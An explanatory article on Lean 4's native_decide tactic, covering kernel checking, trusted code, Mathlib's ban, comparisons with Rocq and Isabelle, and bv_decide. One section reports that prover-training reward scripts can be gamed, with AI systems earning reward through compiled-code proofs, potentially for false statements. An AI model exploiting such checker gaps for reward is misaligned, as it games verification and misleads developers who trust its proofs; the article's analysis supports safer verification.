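# native_decide in Lean: whether proofs that trust compiled code should count, in mathematics and in prover training

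## How Lean checks a proof, and what native_decide asks it to take on trust

Lean is a programming language and proof assistant. People write definitions, theorems and proofs in it, and a program checks the proofs. The current generation, Lean 4, includes releases such as 4.28 and 4.35. Mathematicians use Lean with Mathlib, a large library of formal mathematics that volunteers maintain. Programmers use it to prove that software meets a specification. AI companies and academic groups use it to train language models to prove theorems, because Lean can check every attempt without a human referee.

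Lean users have argued for years about native_decide, a command that proves statements a program can test, for example that exactly 11 of the whole numbers below 1000 have three divisors. It compiles the test, runs it, and has Lean accept the answer. The run is fast, but it happens outside the small checking program that people otherwise rely on to trust Lean proofs. Some users would refuse every proof that depends on such a run. Others would count these proofs as long as the dependence is visible, and still others would accept them provisionally, until someone supplies a proof that Lean has checked completely. Much of the disagreement depends on what Lean checks in an ordinary proof and which part of that native_decide leaves out.

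### Statements, terms and the kernel

Every expression in Lean has a type. The numeral 5 has the type Nat, the natural numbers, and true has the type Bool, which contains only true and false. A statement is itself a type, and proving it means constructing a term (an expression) of that type, as Gong explains in a set of university course notes. For instance, a proof of "if A then B" is a function that takes any proof of A and returns a proof of B. Checking a proof therefore means mechanically checking that an expression has the claimed type.

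Proof terms for real theorems can be enormous, and hardly anyone writes them by hand. People instead write scripts of tactics, which are commands that each produce part of a proof term. For example, the tactic induction splits a claim about all natural numbers into a base case and a step, and omega searches for a proof of a linear inequality. The component that runs tactics and turns source text into complete terms is called the elaborator. It is big, and any user can extend it with new tactics, so it almost certainly contains bugs. These bugs matter little for the validity of a proof term, because tactics must still produce a term, which Lean passes to the kernel to check.

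The kernel is the small part of Lean that checks finished proof terms against the rules of its logic. According to the *Elaboration and Compilation* chapter of the official Lean Language Reference, it is written in C++ and implements a version of the Calculus of Constructions, a logic built on types. The chapter also mentions independent reimplementations in Rust and in Lean itself. To check a theorem, the kernel works out the type of the proof term and compares it with the type that states the theorem. According to *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide to writing such a checker, this comparison determines whether a proof is correct.

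The comparison involves computation. The kernel treats two expressions as the same if its rules for simplifying expressions, called reduction rules, bring them to the same form. Given 2 + 2 = 4, it reduces 2 + 2 to 4 and is left with 4 = 4, which the term rfl (for "reflexivity") proves. Ordinary Lean proofs use this built-in evaluator all the time, so the dispute over native_decide concerns only computations that a program other than the kernel carries out, not proof by computation in general.

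### Axioms and the trusted code base

An axiom in Lean is a constant declared with a type but no definition. If the type is a statement, the constant counts as a proof of it. A user can declare an axiom that is false. The Lean Language Reference's *Axioms* gives a two-line example that declares an axiom of type False, the statement with no proof, and derives 2 = 5 from it. The kernel accepts this because it checks only whether a derivation is correct given the axioms, not whether the axioms are true.

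Ordinary Lean mathematics relies on three standard axioms. propext makes two statements equal when each implies the other. Classical.choice produces an element of any type that has at least one. Quot.sound makes related elements equal in the quotient, the type built by merging them. Mathematicians are comfortable with all three, and the manual describes them as known to be consistent.

The command #print axioms, followed by a theorem's name, lists every axiom that the theorem depends on, directly or through other theorems. Lean's editor shows blue double check marks beside a theorem once the kernel has accepted it, but according to the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, the marks appear even if a lemma the theorem depends on contains sorry, the placeholder for a missing proof. Lean turns each sorry into a use of an axiom named sorryAx, so #print axioms reveals the gap. If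 the list contains nothing beyond the three standard axioms, the proof has no such gap. The list doesn't show whether the theorem's formal statement means what its author intended.

A proof's trusted code base is all the software that must be correct for an accepted proof to be valid. *Type Checking in Lean 4* reproduces an itemised list by Mario Carneiro, a logician and longtime Lean contributor. Anyone who relies on a Lean proof trusts that the logic is sound, including the kernel's built-in shortcuts for numbers and strings, that the elaborator translated the statement correctly, and that the hardware and operating system worked correctly. Anyone who relies on the output of a compiled Lean program also trusts the Lean compiler (which translates Lean into C), the C compiler, and every override, an annotation that makes the compiler run different code from the definition the kernel sees.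 These additional items don't matter for an ordinary theorem, because it never has to run. Even a compiled tactic adds nothing to the list, because the kernel checks the term it produces.

A skeptical reader can further shrink the list of things to trust by exporting the proof and running an external checker on it. The checker is separate from Lean's build process, and may be written in another programming language by people who have never worked on Lean's source code. A bug in one kernel then lets an invalid proof through only if the other checker has the same bug.

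### Three ways to decide a proposition

The result of a compiled run enters a proof through a decidable proposition, which is a statement that comes with a program returning true or false together with a justification. According to an introduction by lean-ja, a Japanese Lean community, a value of type Decidable p is either isTrue with a proof of p, or isFalse with a proof that p fails. The function decide drops the proof and keeps only the Boolean, as the Lean Language Reference explains. A theorem in the core library, of_decide_eq_true, states that if decide p equals true, then p holds. The kernel has checked that theorem like any other, so going from the Boolean to the statement requires no additional trust.

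Lean assembles these programs from parts. In a chat thread that rzeta0 opened in 2025, *where to read about `decide`*, the Lean developer Kyle Miller described the system as a patchwork of decision algorithms to which anyone can add. In the example from lean-ja, the tactic `decide` at first cannot prove that 4 is even, because Lean knows no algorithm for the library's definition of evenness (n is even if some number added to itself gives n). The author then proves that n is even exactly when n % 2 = 0, where % gives the remainder, and registers that test as the algorithm for evenness. After that, `decide` proves the claim. Miller distinguished three outcomes: the algorithm returns true, which closes the goal; it returns false, which shows that the goal is wrong; or the evaluation gets stuck.

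Classical logic supplies a Decidable value for every proposition, including the Collatz conjecture, but that value comes from the axiom Classical.choice and provides no algorithm for deciding the proposition. Reduction gets permanently stuck when it reaches the axiom, and the compiler cannot generate code for it either.

When an algorithm does exist, Lean 4 offers three ways to run it, all described in the tactics chapter of the Lean Language Reference. With plain decide, the elaborator reduces the program to isTrue, then sends the kernel a term that makes it repeat the reduction. The elaborator can't unfold definitions that library authors have marked to prevent it, and it fails when it reaches one. With decide +kernel, only the kernel does the reduction, and it ignores the markings and can unfold everything. The third form, decide +native, also called native_decide, compiles the program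 and runs it.

| Form | What evaluates the test | Share of the test the kernel computes itself | Addition to the trusted code base |
|---|---|---|---|
| decide | the elaborator, then the kernel | all of it | none |
| decide +kernel | the kernel | all of it | none |
| native_decide | compiled code or an interpreter | none of it | compiler, interpreter, overrides |

People use `native_decide` because kernel reduction is slow. The kernel works on symbolic expressions. To filter a list, it unfolds the definition of filtering, substitutes the arguments into a copy of the body, finds the next piece it can simplify, and repeats the process, building new expression trees as it goes. Compiled code does the same step with a few machine instructions on data already in memory.

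The compiler and the kernel receive different versions of a program. According to the Lean Language Reference, the compiler gets a recursive function as its author wrote it, while the kernel gets a translation in which more basic constructions replace the recursion. For simple functions these are the recursors that come with each data type, and the kernel handles them reasonably well. For others, Lean uses well-founded recursion, where the function recurses on a proof that some quantity shrinks at every call. The kernel may then have to carry these proofs through the evaluation, and sometimes it cannot finish, so `decide` and `decide +kernel` both fail. The compiler replaces every proof with a dummy value. The kernel has fast built-in routines for natural-number arithmetic, so the slow part is the loop around the arithmetic. Over a long computation, the kernel can be several orders of magnitude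 slower than compiled code, which in practice is often the difference between a proof that checks in seconds and one that never finishes.

Unless a project asks Lean to precompile its modules to machine code, Lean interprets the compiler's intermediate code, so most users of `native_decide` don't get fully native execution. Interpretation is still far faster than reduction, because the interpreter handles ordinary data and can call the compiled library functions that ship with Lean.

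### The mechanism up to Lean 4.28

Up to Lean 4.28, native_decide depended on a special rule inside the kernel. Two declarations supported it, and without their comments they look roughly like this:

```lean
opaque reduceBool (b : Bool) : Bool := b
axiom ofReduceBool (a b : Bool) (h : reduceBool a = b) : a = b
```

The function reduceBool returns its argument unchanged, but it is marked opaque, which prevents the kernel from unfolding the definition and using that fact. Lean's source comments, as LeanSearch reproduces them, describe the separate rule the kernel had for reduceBool. To reduce reduceBool c, the kernel called the Lean interpreter to evaluate c, then replaced the whole expression with the result. It did so only if c was a constant, meaning the name of something already defined.

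Kyle Miller explained the rest in *Linter for native_decide*, a thread Rothgang opened in 2025. Suppose the goal is a decidable proposition p.

1. The tactic adds an auxiliary definition, a constant of type Bool whose value is decide p. Call it aux. This gives the kernel's rule the constant it needs, and gives the compiler something to compile.
2. The tactic adds an auxiliary lemma that states p, with the proof term of_decide_eq_true (Lean.ofReduceBool aux true rfl).
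3. The kernel checks the lemma. If it accepts, native_decide uses the lemma as the proof of p.

The innermost part of the proof term, rfl, has to prove reduceBool aux = true. Since rfl can only prove that a thing equals itself, the kernel must check whether the two sides reduce to the same form, and to do this it runs the compiled code for aux. If the code returns true, the sides match. The axiom ofReduceBool then turns reduceBool aux = true into aux = true. Since aux is defined as decide p, this means decide p = true, and of_decide_eq_true yields p.

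As mathematics, the axiom is harmless. The Lean Language Reference's *Axioms*, in its account of the old design, points out that reduceBool is essentially the identity function, so the axiom amounts to "if a equals b, then a equals b". The risk comes from the kernel's special rule. If a run returned true for a Boolean that the logic evaluates to false, the kernel would accept a false equation, and later proofs could reason correctly from it to false conclusions. The axiom is there to make reliance on compiled code visible. Every use of native_decide passes through ofReduceBool, so #print axioms lists that name for the theorem and for anything built on it. The real definition of reduceBool also mentions Lean.trustCompiler, an axiom that states only the trivial proposition True, so that even a proof that calls reduceBool by some other route can be identified. Both names appear in a printout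 that the Lean developer Joachim Breitner posted in 2026, in *Heads up*, for a theorem proved by bv_decide, a tactic for fixed-width binary arithmetic that relies on compiled runs in the same way.

Carneiro stated the underlying assumption most exactly in *Type theory of lean 4*, a thread that Cheval opened in 2022, which discussed whether Carneiro's consistency proof for Lean 3's logic still held for Lean 4. He first replied that reduceBool made it hopeless to prove anything about consistency. A minute later he corrected himself, saying that the argument works if one assumes that every application of reduceBool agrees with the mathematical model's notion of equality. Each use of native_decide therefore adds the assumption that a particular program, when run, returned the value that its definition has in the logic. This is surely true for most programs most of the time, but the kernel does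 not verify it.

The assumption holds only if the compiler and interpreter work correctly. According to the source comments, they add about 30,000 lines to the trusted code, which is a lot for a proof checker. If the run calls a function written in another language, that function's implementation must be trusted too. External checkers cannot check these proofs because they have no Lean compiler to call. In the same 2022 thread, Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, explained that he had added reduceBool for users who do not mind large trusted code bases. He never intended it for formalized mathematics, and compared those users to people in software verification who already trust complex automatic solvers.

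Lean's developers provided one mechanism for passing Booleans from compiled code back to the logic and another for natural numbers. The source comments rule out a general version because converting an arbitrary runtime object back into an expression of the logic is hard. A native_decide run returns a single bit. Lean 4.29 replaced the kernel's call to the interpreter with a separate axiom for each run, and Lean 4.35 removed the old mechanisms entirely, but the kernel still accepts that bit without checking it.

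### An honest example

The claim about divisors needs nothing beyond Lean's core library:

```lean
theorem three_divisors :
    ((List.range 1000).filter fun n =>
      ((List.range (n + 1)).filter fun d =>
        d != 0 && n % d == 0).length == 3).length = 11 := by
  native_decide
```

List.range 1000 is the list of numbers from 0 to 999. For each n in it, the inner filter collects the numbers d that divide n, and the outer filter keeps n if there are exactly three of them. The theorem states that 11 numbers remain.

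A person can confirm this without a computer. A number has exactly three divisors when it is the square of a prime p, and those divisors are 1, p and p². Eleven primes have squares below 1000, namely 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17, 19, 23, 29 and 31. The square of 31 is 961, and the square of the next prime, 37, is 1369.

The proof by native_decide contains none of this. The compiled program tries every d from 1 to n for every n, which comes to 499,500 remainders, counts the numbers that pass, compares the count with 11 and returns true. In Lean 4.28 the kernel checks only that the statement is well formed, that aux is a Boolean and stands for decide applied to this statement, and that the axiom and of_decide_eq_true fit together to give the theorem. These checks rule out, for instance, a tactic that runs a test for one statement and attaches the answer to another. The kernel receives true from the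 interpreter and does not recompute the remainders, so its own work would be practically the same if the list had gone up to a million.

If the author had miscounted and written 12, the run would return false, reduceBool aux would reduce to false, rfl would fail to match false with true, and Lean would reject the proof. So native_decide catches honest mistakes, provided the run computes what the definition specifies. Even this small example depends on that condition, because the compiler replaces the remainder operation on natural numbers with a C routine, though nobody doubts that routine for inputs below 1000. A reader who wants to be sure can try decide +kernel, which has the kernel do all the divisions itself. Half a million divisions may well be feasible, if slow. Alternatively, someone can formalize the argument about squares of primes, which would leave only a short list of primes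 to check. Either way, the compiler's axioms disappear from the #print axioms list, and the theorem's statement does not change.

### The proof checker as a source of reward

A neural prover is a language model trained to write formal proofs. Training usually starts with a model already trained on a large amount of text and code, and a collection of theorem statements in Lean, many without known formal proofs. The model generates a batch of attempts at each statement, and a script runs Lean on every attempt. Attempts that Lean accepts earn a reward, typically 1, and the rest earn 0. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make text like the rewarded attempts more likely, and the cycle repeats with the updated model. Some groups instead collect the accepted proofs and train on those, which has a similar effect. Nobody reads most of the proofs. The method is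 appealing because a proof checker, unlike a human judge or a second language model, is supposed to be impossible to fool with a persuasive but incorrect proof.

How far that holds depends on what the script accepts. A file that uses native_decide produces no error and no warning about a missing proof. If the script looks only for errors and for sorry, a proof that relies on compiled code earns the same reward as one the kernel has checked in full. In December 2025 GasStationManager reported in *Automated verification of native_decide* that AI systems were known to produce such proofs, naming the theorem provers Aristotle and Kimina Prover and the general-purpose model Claude Opus 4.5. The post called most of these uses benign, but noted that known exploits of the tactic prove False. The Lean Language Reference is stricter by default. It separates honest proof attempts from possibly malicious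 ones, and puts AI-generated proofs that no one has reviewed in the second group.

When the reward accepts compiled runs, a model can earn it without the reasoning a developer wants to train. For three_divisors, the model earned the reward with a single word. Choosing a tactic suited to a statement that a program can test took some judgment, and a mathematician with a laptop might well have made the same choice, but it took no idea about primes. The theorem is true and the run was correct, yet the reward did not go to reasoning about divisors. The compiled code and the definition may also disagree somewhere. A model that happens on such a disagreement earns the same reward for a false statement, and training then makes the text that led there more likely. A script that rejects every proof with a compiler axiom in its list would withhold the reward in both cases, but it would also withhold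 it from legitimate computations that are too long for the kernel to repeat.

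## The case for refusing proofs that rely on compiled code

Rejecting every proof that depends on a compiler axiom is already the norm in formal mathematics. *Did you prove it?*, the Lean community's guidelines for people who announce a Lean proof, requires that the project build without errors, that the build include the main theorem, and that the formal statement mean what its author claims. It also requires that #print axioms list no axioms beyond the three standard ones, which is the kernel-only rule. The page never mentions native_decide, but the rule excludes it because the tactic adds Lean.ofReduceBool to the list up to Lean 4.28 and an axiom with _native in its name from 4.29 on. Anyone can apply the rule without understanding the proof or the computation in it.

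### Mathlib's ban and its enforcement

Mathlib does not allow native_decide because the tactic relies on the entire Lean compiler, which is large and complicated. Mathlib's *Linter against deprecated syntax*, the documentation for a program that flags unwanted patterns in source code, says that it is therefore "probably possible to prove False" with the tactic at present. Any statement follows from False, so a library containing such a proof could be used to prove anything.

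A library also has a reputation to protect. In the thread *About native_decide*, opened by Moreira-Rosa (2025), Weiyi Wang was content to use the tactic in personal projects but expected to be more pessimistic as a Mathlib maintainer, because the idea that Mathlib could be wrong is "contagious, even if it isn't true". Axioms spread in a similar way, because if a basic lemma depends on a compiled run, so does every theorem that uses it, including those by people who have never heard of native_decide.

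In late May 2025, Mathlib's ban on native_decide was still only a convention. Rothgang pointed out that continuous integration, the automated checks on proposed changes, did not enforce it, and submitted a linter as pull request 25297. Eric Wieser asked whether the real need was a check on axioms. Kyle Miller at first agreed, then decided that a linter was worth having too, since it can give quick feedback and explain why Mathlib doesn't allow the tactic. Julian Berman suggested running nanoda, an external checker written in Rust, which would both re-check Mathlib's declarations and confirm that they used no extra axioms.

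Mathlib has since adopted both ideas. Its linter option is linter.style.nativeDecide, though according to the documentation the linter may miss the tactic when someone writes it in an older configuration syntax. By January 2026 Mathlib was also running nanoda every day, so a use that the linter missed would still fail there.

Hanson (2026) asked, in *Why does the daily Nanoda check allow `Lean.trustCompiler`?*, why the nanoda configuration permitted that axiom in addition to the three standard ones. Chris Bailey explained that Lean's core library, which every Mathlib file imports, defines `reduceBool` and `reduceNat` using `trustCompiler`. Both definitions are opaque, but a checker still has to check their types, so nanoda has to permit the axiom even if no theorem in Mathlib uses it. The configuration does not permit `Lean.ofReduceBool`, which every `native_decide` proof needed at the time.

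Permitting trustCompiler would have been a mistake in a check that relied on Lean's own kernel. Robin Arnez posted a short derivation of ofReduceBool from trustCompiler alone, which worked because the kernel of that period ran compiled code whenever it encountered reduceBool. Nanoda can't run compiled code, so there trustCompiler is only an axiom that True is true. A list of permitted axioms also excludes the native axioms of Lean 4.29 and later without any change. The list's fourth entry, trustCompiler, has had no effect since Lean 4.35 removed that axiom.

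### Checking a proof with a second program

A user who has never seen a compiler bug could still object to native_decide on a principle older than Lean. In the late 1960s the Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn designed Automath, a language for writing complete proofs that a small program could check. The logician Henk Barendregt later named the de Bruijn criterion after him. Under this criterion, a proof assistant may search for proofs by any means, as long as it outputs an object that a small, simple program can check. A skeptic then doesn't have to trust the assistant, and can write a new checker if no existing one seems good enough.

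Ordinary Lean proofs meet this requirement. According to The Lean Language Reference for version 4.37, Lean now ships with five kernels: the official one, two verified kernels written in Lean and Rust (con-leche and con-ron), and two independently developed checkers (nanoda and the partially verified lean4lean). Having several is useful because the official kernel has had bugs. Mario Carneiro said in *Trusting native_decide* (Voss, 2025) that the official kernel's list of built-in shortcuts had kept growing, and that this had introduced two soundness bugs, which could let the kernel accept an invalid proof.

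Independent checkers cannot confirm the result of a compiled run. Up to Lean 4.28, checkers without access to the Lean compiler could not process the step at all. Since 4.29, the result has been an ordinary axiom, so a checker can verify the rest of the proof but can only accept or refuse the axiom. Running the same compiler again on another machine would guard against a hardware fault but repeat any error in the compiler.

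Carneiro, who wrote the checker lean4lean, has considered what it would need to support native_decide. He would have to formalize the compiler's intermediate code, and enough of the compiler to prove that this code matches the kernel's version of the program. Lean produces both versions from the original definition but doesn't store that definition in the compiled file, so lean4lean would lack some of the evidence it needs.

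The Equational Theories Project, a large collaboration that began in September 2024, faced this problem in practice. It set out to determine which simple algebraic laws imply which others (*The Equational Theories Project*, 2025). One supporting theorem stated that the project's list of laws was complete up to a certain size. Its proof used native_decide, with a comment that avoiding the tactic would take more serious engineering.

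Monticone (2024) reported in *Mathlib Bump* that lean4checker, which replays a project's stored proofs through Lean's kernel, rejected this theorem on November 2, 2024, during an update to Lean 4.13.0. Joachim Breitner worked out that the proof was old but lean4checker had not checked it before. Until the update, the project's script had checked only one file, which defined nothing of interest, and a run that supposedly covered every proof had taken four seconds.

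The failure was not evidence against the theorem, because lean4checker failed with the same kind of error when Carneiro gave it a native_decide proof of true = true. The tool had restored the definition the kernel had to evaluate, but not its compiled code, so the kernel had nothing to run. Carneiro found the steps missing from the tool. Breitner thought a fix might need an option to turn it off, since some users may not want a checker to run arbitrary code from the file they are checking.

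Terence Tao suggested temporarily disabling the checker. Shreyas Srinivas preferred to comment out the proof, but the project merged a new proof instead. A day after the failure, Carneiro (2024), in *LawsComplete by proof term generation*, had a replacement without native_decide, which he called "way faster and cheaper" than the earlier attempt to avoid native_decide. Breitner attributed much of the speed to moving a search out of the kernel. The new program looked up each law's position in the list while building the proof and wrote it into the proof term, so the kernel only had to confirm the entry.

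In this case, following the strict rule took an expert about a day of work and led to a better proof. Other computations in the project were harder to bring inside Lean. Rute (2025) asked in *Checks for correctness* what the project verified, and Andrés Goens replied that its users still had to trust the program that derived implications by chaining others together. Srinivas recalled that an unfinished theorem covering the entire result had used native_decide.

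### Trusting more than the compiler

Carneiro (2025), in *ofReduceBool and all that*, objected that the user was trusting "an unbounded set of extensions to the compiler", not just the one program that the name trustCompiler suggests. Developers could test a single program and perhaps one day verify it. The extensions are the overrides, which any file can add, and the old axiom looked the same whichever overrides a run had used. Carneiro concluded that the axiom was of little use for judging trust, except to someone checking that it was absent. Yaël Dillies made a similar point in the thread that GasStationManager opened, calling native_decide more of an axiom scheme (a template that generates many axioms) than a single axiom.

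Henrik Böving disagreed about bv_decide, the tactic for fixed-width binary arithmetic, because it runs a known program and the only overrides that apply are in Lean's core library, where people can review them. Carneiro answered that a reader of the axiom list couldn't tell whether the axiom came from bv_decide or from something else. He posted a file in which bv_decide appeared to prove False, and none of the later inspections he tried showed anything suspicious. Breitner explained that since Lean 4.29, clicking on the name of a run's axiom leads to the tactic that added it. But the axiom states only that a certain Boolean equals true, and still doesn't list the overrides used in the run.

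Alex Meiburg proposed a restricted version of native_decide in *idea* (2025), but it met technical objections. His option would reject any run involving code attached through implemented_by or extern. He hoped mathematicians would accept the remaining proofs if False became hard enough to prove. Wieser replied that this would rule out adding natural numbers, since compiled addition is attached in this way. Meiburg then suggested banning only implemented_by, but Wieser pointed out that a user can imitate it with extern and a companion annotation, and that csimp, which Meiburg had wanted to keep, is also unsafe. Kim Morrison, a Lean developer, called the csimp problem fixable but low priority.

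Carneiro thought that Lean should instead report which overrides a run had used, so that users could approve the ones needed for numbers. The compiler would have to record them as it ran, because they can't all be recovered afterward. As long as Lean keeps no such record, a project can enforce a ban on all compiled runs, but it would have to examine each run to accept only the safe ones.

### Proofs that no person has reviewed

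All of this matters more when a language model writes the proof. The manual groups such proofs with malicious ones until someone reviews them. It defines an honest author as one who may make mistakes or use buggy tactics, but doesn't write code whose only purpose is to get around the system. If the author is honest, a reader of a native_decide proof has to ask whether the compiler happened to go wrong on that one program, which is unlikely. A malicious author can search for a program that the compiler gets wrong, or write an override that guarantees a wrong result, and the reader has to rule out every such possibility.

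The manual calls native evaluation generally trustworthy inside honest tactics such as bv_decide, where the trusted code is larger but still "fixed and vetted". Code in an unreviewed file has not been vetted, and whoever wrote the proof could also have written the overrides. For high-risk cases, such as proof competitions with large rewards and unaligned AI, the manual recommends checking with several independent kernels, but none of them can confirm a compiled run. The same concern applies to prover training even without harmful intent, because the model is rewarded for any proof that passes.

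A case from early 2026 shows that a strict limit on axioms can also help with honest mistakes. In *LeanCert imported*, Tao (2026) announced that PNT+, a project to formalize the prime number theorem and related estimates, would import LeanCert, a package for verified numerical computation that relies on native_decide. About a week later, in *LeanCert for numerical log bounds*, Radisic (2026) offered to use LeanCert to replace 55 lines of handmade bounds on logarithms. Then someone pointed out to Tao that a lower bound for log 2 depended on ten axioms: the three standard ones, the two compiler axioms, and five declared in LeanCert.

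Seven hours after Tao posted the list, another user posted an AI-generated proof that one of those five, a bound on the derivatives of a Gaussian function, was false. Alejandro Radisic soon removed all five, so the only nonstandard axioms left were the compiler axioms. The false axiom was unrelated to compiled code, but a project with the kernel-only rule would have rejected the bound before anyone had to work out which of the extra axioms were harmless. Johan Commelin took the episode as a strong signal to aim for the three standard axioms when combining AI with formalization. Morrison was pleased that Lean had shown so clearly what was broken, which supports disclosure as much as refusal.

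### Buzzard, Tao and the cost of refusing

Meiburg had introduced the proposal for a restricted tactic by saying that, "afaik" (as far as I know), Kevin Buzzard and Terence Tao had a policy of refusing native_decide proofs. A few days earlier, in Meiburg's *Discussion* (2025), a thread about a package for computing with real numbers, Buzzard had asked whether the package could work with plain decide. He wrote that he couldn't use theorems proved only by native_decide "because it's easy to prove False using it".

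Tao's position is less strict. In the LeanCert discussion he wrote that for uncontroversial numerical calculations, extra axioms were "not an existential issue" as long as the project disclosed them, and he expected it would eventually have to import some very large calculations as axioms. If an import turned out to be bad, he said, the project could replace its results with `sorry` and prove them another way. He would judge differently if the import were for something as basic as Mathlib. Srinivas told Meiburg that the objection in the Equational Theories Project had been his own, because the proof wouldn't pass lean4checker.

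Tao later removed native_decide from one part of PNT+. Alastair Irving had pointed out that the file MediumPNT now depended on it because of a change that barely shortened the proof. Tao agreed to restore the earlier version, partly because other formalizations were already using PNT+ results and would inherit its dependencies. So he tolerates native_decide in numerical work but tries to keep it out of results that others build on.

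One objection to the ban is that its supporters often have little need for the tactic. Buzzard, who leads a project to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem, called his refusal "very cheap for me" because the proof is conceptual rather than computational and he couldn't see where native_decide would help. The ban is harder on users with long computations. In *Proofs by computation*, Mitra (2025) complained that decide was inefficient, that native_decide could not be trusted, and that writing a program to build the proof took a lot of work for each new problem. Alfredo Moreira-Rosa wrote such a program to check the units in physical formulas and found it about ten times slower than native_decide.

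A better method can sometimes remove most of the difficulty of doing without native_decide. In *New subproject*, a thread opened by Tao (2026), Bhavik Mehta reported proving numbers of up to 50 digits prime with Pratt certificates, and up to 70 digits with a related kind, all without native_decide. A Pratt certificate for a number p consists of a number g and the prime factors of p − 1, with further certificates for those factors. The kernel confirms that p is prime by checking that g raised to the power p − 1 leaves remainder 1 when divided by p, and that, for each prime factor q of p − 1, g raised to the power (p − 1)/q does not. Finding the certificate may take a long search, but any program can do it, since the kernel checks the result.

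Some computations are so large that the choice of tactic hardly matters. Participants in the same thread discussed using a chain of about a trillion 30-digit primes to extend a numerical check of the odd Goldbach conjecture (that every odd number above 5 is a sum of three primes). Tao wasn't sure that Lean's primality tests would be practical at that scale, even with native_decide, and was happy to trust rigorous code outside Lean instead. Mehta was more hopeful because a similar computation had taken under 48 hours in 2013.

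The ban causes the most difficulty for computations that compiled code finishes easily but the kernel can't, and for which nobody has a short certificate. Böving described bv_decide as such a case. It turns a statement about binary numbers into a circuit, and the circuits he had seen from users in research and industry had between hundreds and millions of nodes. He didn't expect evaluation in the kernel to scale to that workload. Carneiro replied that nobody was using the tactic in Mathlib, which is true but doesn't help people who verify software.

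## The case for accepting compiled computation as proof

Even the strictest Lean users accept some calculations without a written proof of each step, such as the kernel reducing 2 + 2 to 4. Those who accept compiled computation as proof argue that native_decide only extends this practice to faster code, and that other proof assistants did the same long ago.

### Calculations that need no proof

Henk Barendregt, who named the de Bruijn criterion, also defended proof by calculation. *The Challenge of Computer Mathematics* (Barendregt and Wiedijk, 2005) describes the Poincaré principle, under which certain equations need no proof if an algorithm can check them. One of its examples is the Four Colour Theorem, which states that four colors are enough for any map. The theorem's proof examines 633 configurations and millions of cases, and each case requires checking that some program f returns b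 on input a.

A proof assistant can write out and check every step of such a calculation, but the proof is then about as long as the calculation. Under the Poincaré principle, the checker runs f itself, so the proof stays short. Barendregt and Wiedijk admitted that this puts "somewhat of a strain" on the de Bruijn criterion, because the checking program is no longer as simple. They still thought it justifiable, since the basic steps of a general model of computation are simple.

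That argument works well for an evaluator that carries out those steps one by one, as Lean's kernel mostly does. It is weaker for a compiler, which first translates the program into another language, so a reader must also trust the translation.

Leaving out the steps of a calculation doesn't by itself make more theorems provable. *Explicit convertibility proofs in Pure Type Systems* (Van Doorn, 2013) constructed a version of type theory in which calculations need proofs, and showed that it is equivalent to the usual version. So if the evaluator is correct, skipping the written steps saves time without weakening soundness. On the blog Mathematics and Computation (2016), Andrej Bauer argued that logicians of the last century had studied what people can prove in principle, and that the task now is to prove things in practice. He wanted flexible proof checkers that compute, but said he wasn't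 advocating untrusted ones.

### Where Rocq and Isabelle draw the line

Rocq, the proof assistant formerly called Coq, has a rule that if two statements have the same normal form (the result of simplifying them as far as possible), any proof of one is a proof of the other. Melquiond (2026), in *Rocq's Conversion and Reduction Engines*, sets out how to prove a statement Q with it:

1. Write a function f that returns true or false, and define a property P.
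2. Prove once that whenever f(x) is true, P(x) holds.
3. Find a y for which P(y) simplifies to the same thing as Q.
4. Have the kernel confirm that f(y) evaluates to true.

This is called proof by reflection, and native_decide follows the same pattern. The systems differ in what they let carry out the last step.

Rocq's kernel has two fast evaluators besides its ordinary one. vm_compute compiles the term to bytecode and runs it on a modified OCaml interpreter, and native_compute compiles it to machine code with OCaml's native compiler. A mark in the proof term records which evaluator to use. The documentation in OCaml's *package rocq-runtime* lists a kernel module that compares terms "by compiling to OCaml code", so running compiled code is part of the kernel's own check. In a forum thread, *Using coqnative compiled files in other files*, one user timed the same proof about a definite integral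 with both and found native_compute about five times faster.

Rocq's axiom list doesn't show this reliance on a compiler, but it does show some other assumptions the engines rely on. According to Rocq's manual, the built-in floating-point operations are axioms, which the command Print Assumptions lists, and both engines use the processor's own floating-point instructions, on the assumption that these follow the IEEE 754 standard.

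Isabelle keeps compiled runs outside its kernel. Theorems normally come from the kernel's inference rules, but Isabelle also allows oracles, which produce theorems without a derivation. Its eval method generates ML code from the definitions, runs it, and uses an oracle to turn the answer into a theorem. *Streaming LRAT Certificates into Lean Theorems* (Szeider, 2026) points out that an oracle theorem carries a tag instead of an axiom. Isabelle users can swap in a faster algorithm by proving that it equals the original, but they can also map a function to handwritten ML without proving anything, much as Lean's overrides allow.

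| Method | Extra code that a reader trusts | How the reliance shows |
|---|---|---|
| Rocq, vm_compute | bytecode compiler and interpreter | it doesn't |
| Rocq, native_compute | OCaml's native compiler and Rocq's translation to OCaml | it doesn't |
| Isabelle, eval | code generator, ML system, handwritten mappings | an oracle tag |
| Lean 4.29 and later, native_decide | compiler, interpreter, overrides | one native axiom per run |

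Lean therefore makes the use of compiled code more visible than Rocq does, and someone who accepts a Rocq proof that uses native_compute can't consistently reject native_decide just because it involves a compiler. The stronger objection is that Lean's compiler may replace a function with entirely different code, whereas Melquiond describes Rocq's translation to OCaml as mostly straightforward, with functions becoming functions and constructors becoming constructors. The older systems are a precedent for trusting compiled evaluation in general, but a weaker one for trusting Lean's compiler with every override a user might add.

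### How bv_decide works

The best example of a careful compiled proof in Lean is bv_decide, the tactic for fixed-width binary arithmetic. Lean's documentation uses it to prove that for any two 64-bit numbers a and b, (a AND b) + (a XOR b) = a OR b, where the operations in capitals work on each bit separately. The equation holds because AND and XOR never both give 1 in the same position, so the addition never carries. A program can't check every case because there are 2¹²⁸ pairs of inputs.

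Lean's account of the tactic's design describes roughly these steps:

1. The tactic assumes that the goal is false and looks for a contradiction, after simplifying all the assumptions.
2. It represents the assumptions as a single formula, stored as ordinary data.
3. A program called a bit-blaster turns the formula into a circuit of logic gates that handles each bit separately.
4. The tactic turns the circuit into a list of clauses, each of which requires at least one of several bits to have a given value.
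5. It passes the clauses to CaDiCaL, a SAT solver, which searches for bit values that satisfy all of them. If CaDiCaL finds some, they are a counterexample, and the tactic reports them and stops. Otherwise CaDiCaL writes a certificate in a format called LRAT.
6. A checker written in Lean goes through the certificate. A typical line adds a clause and names the earlier clauses that force it, and the last line adds the empty clause, which nothing can satisfy.

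Lean's library contains kernel-checked proofs that the bit-blaster preserves the formula's meaning and that the checker approves a certificate only if the clauses have no solution. Lean runs these two programs on the formula at hand as compiled code, not in the kernel, and the answer enters the proof as an axiom, as with native_decide.

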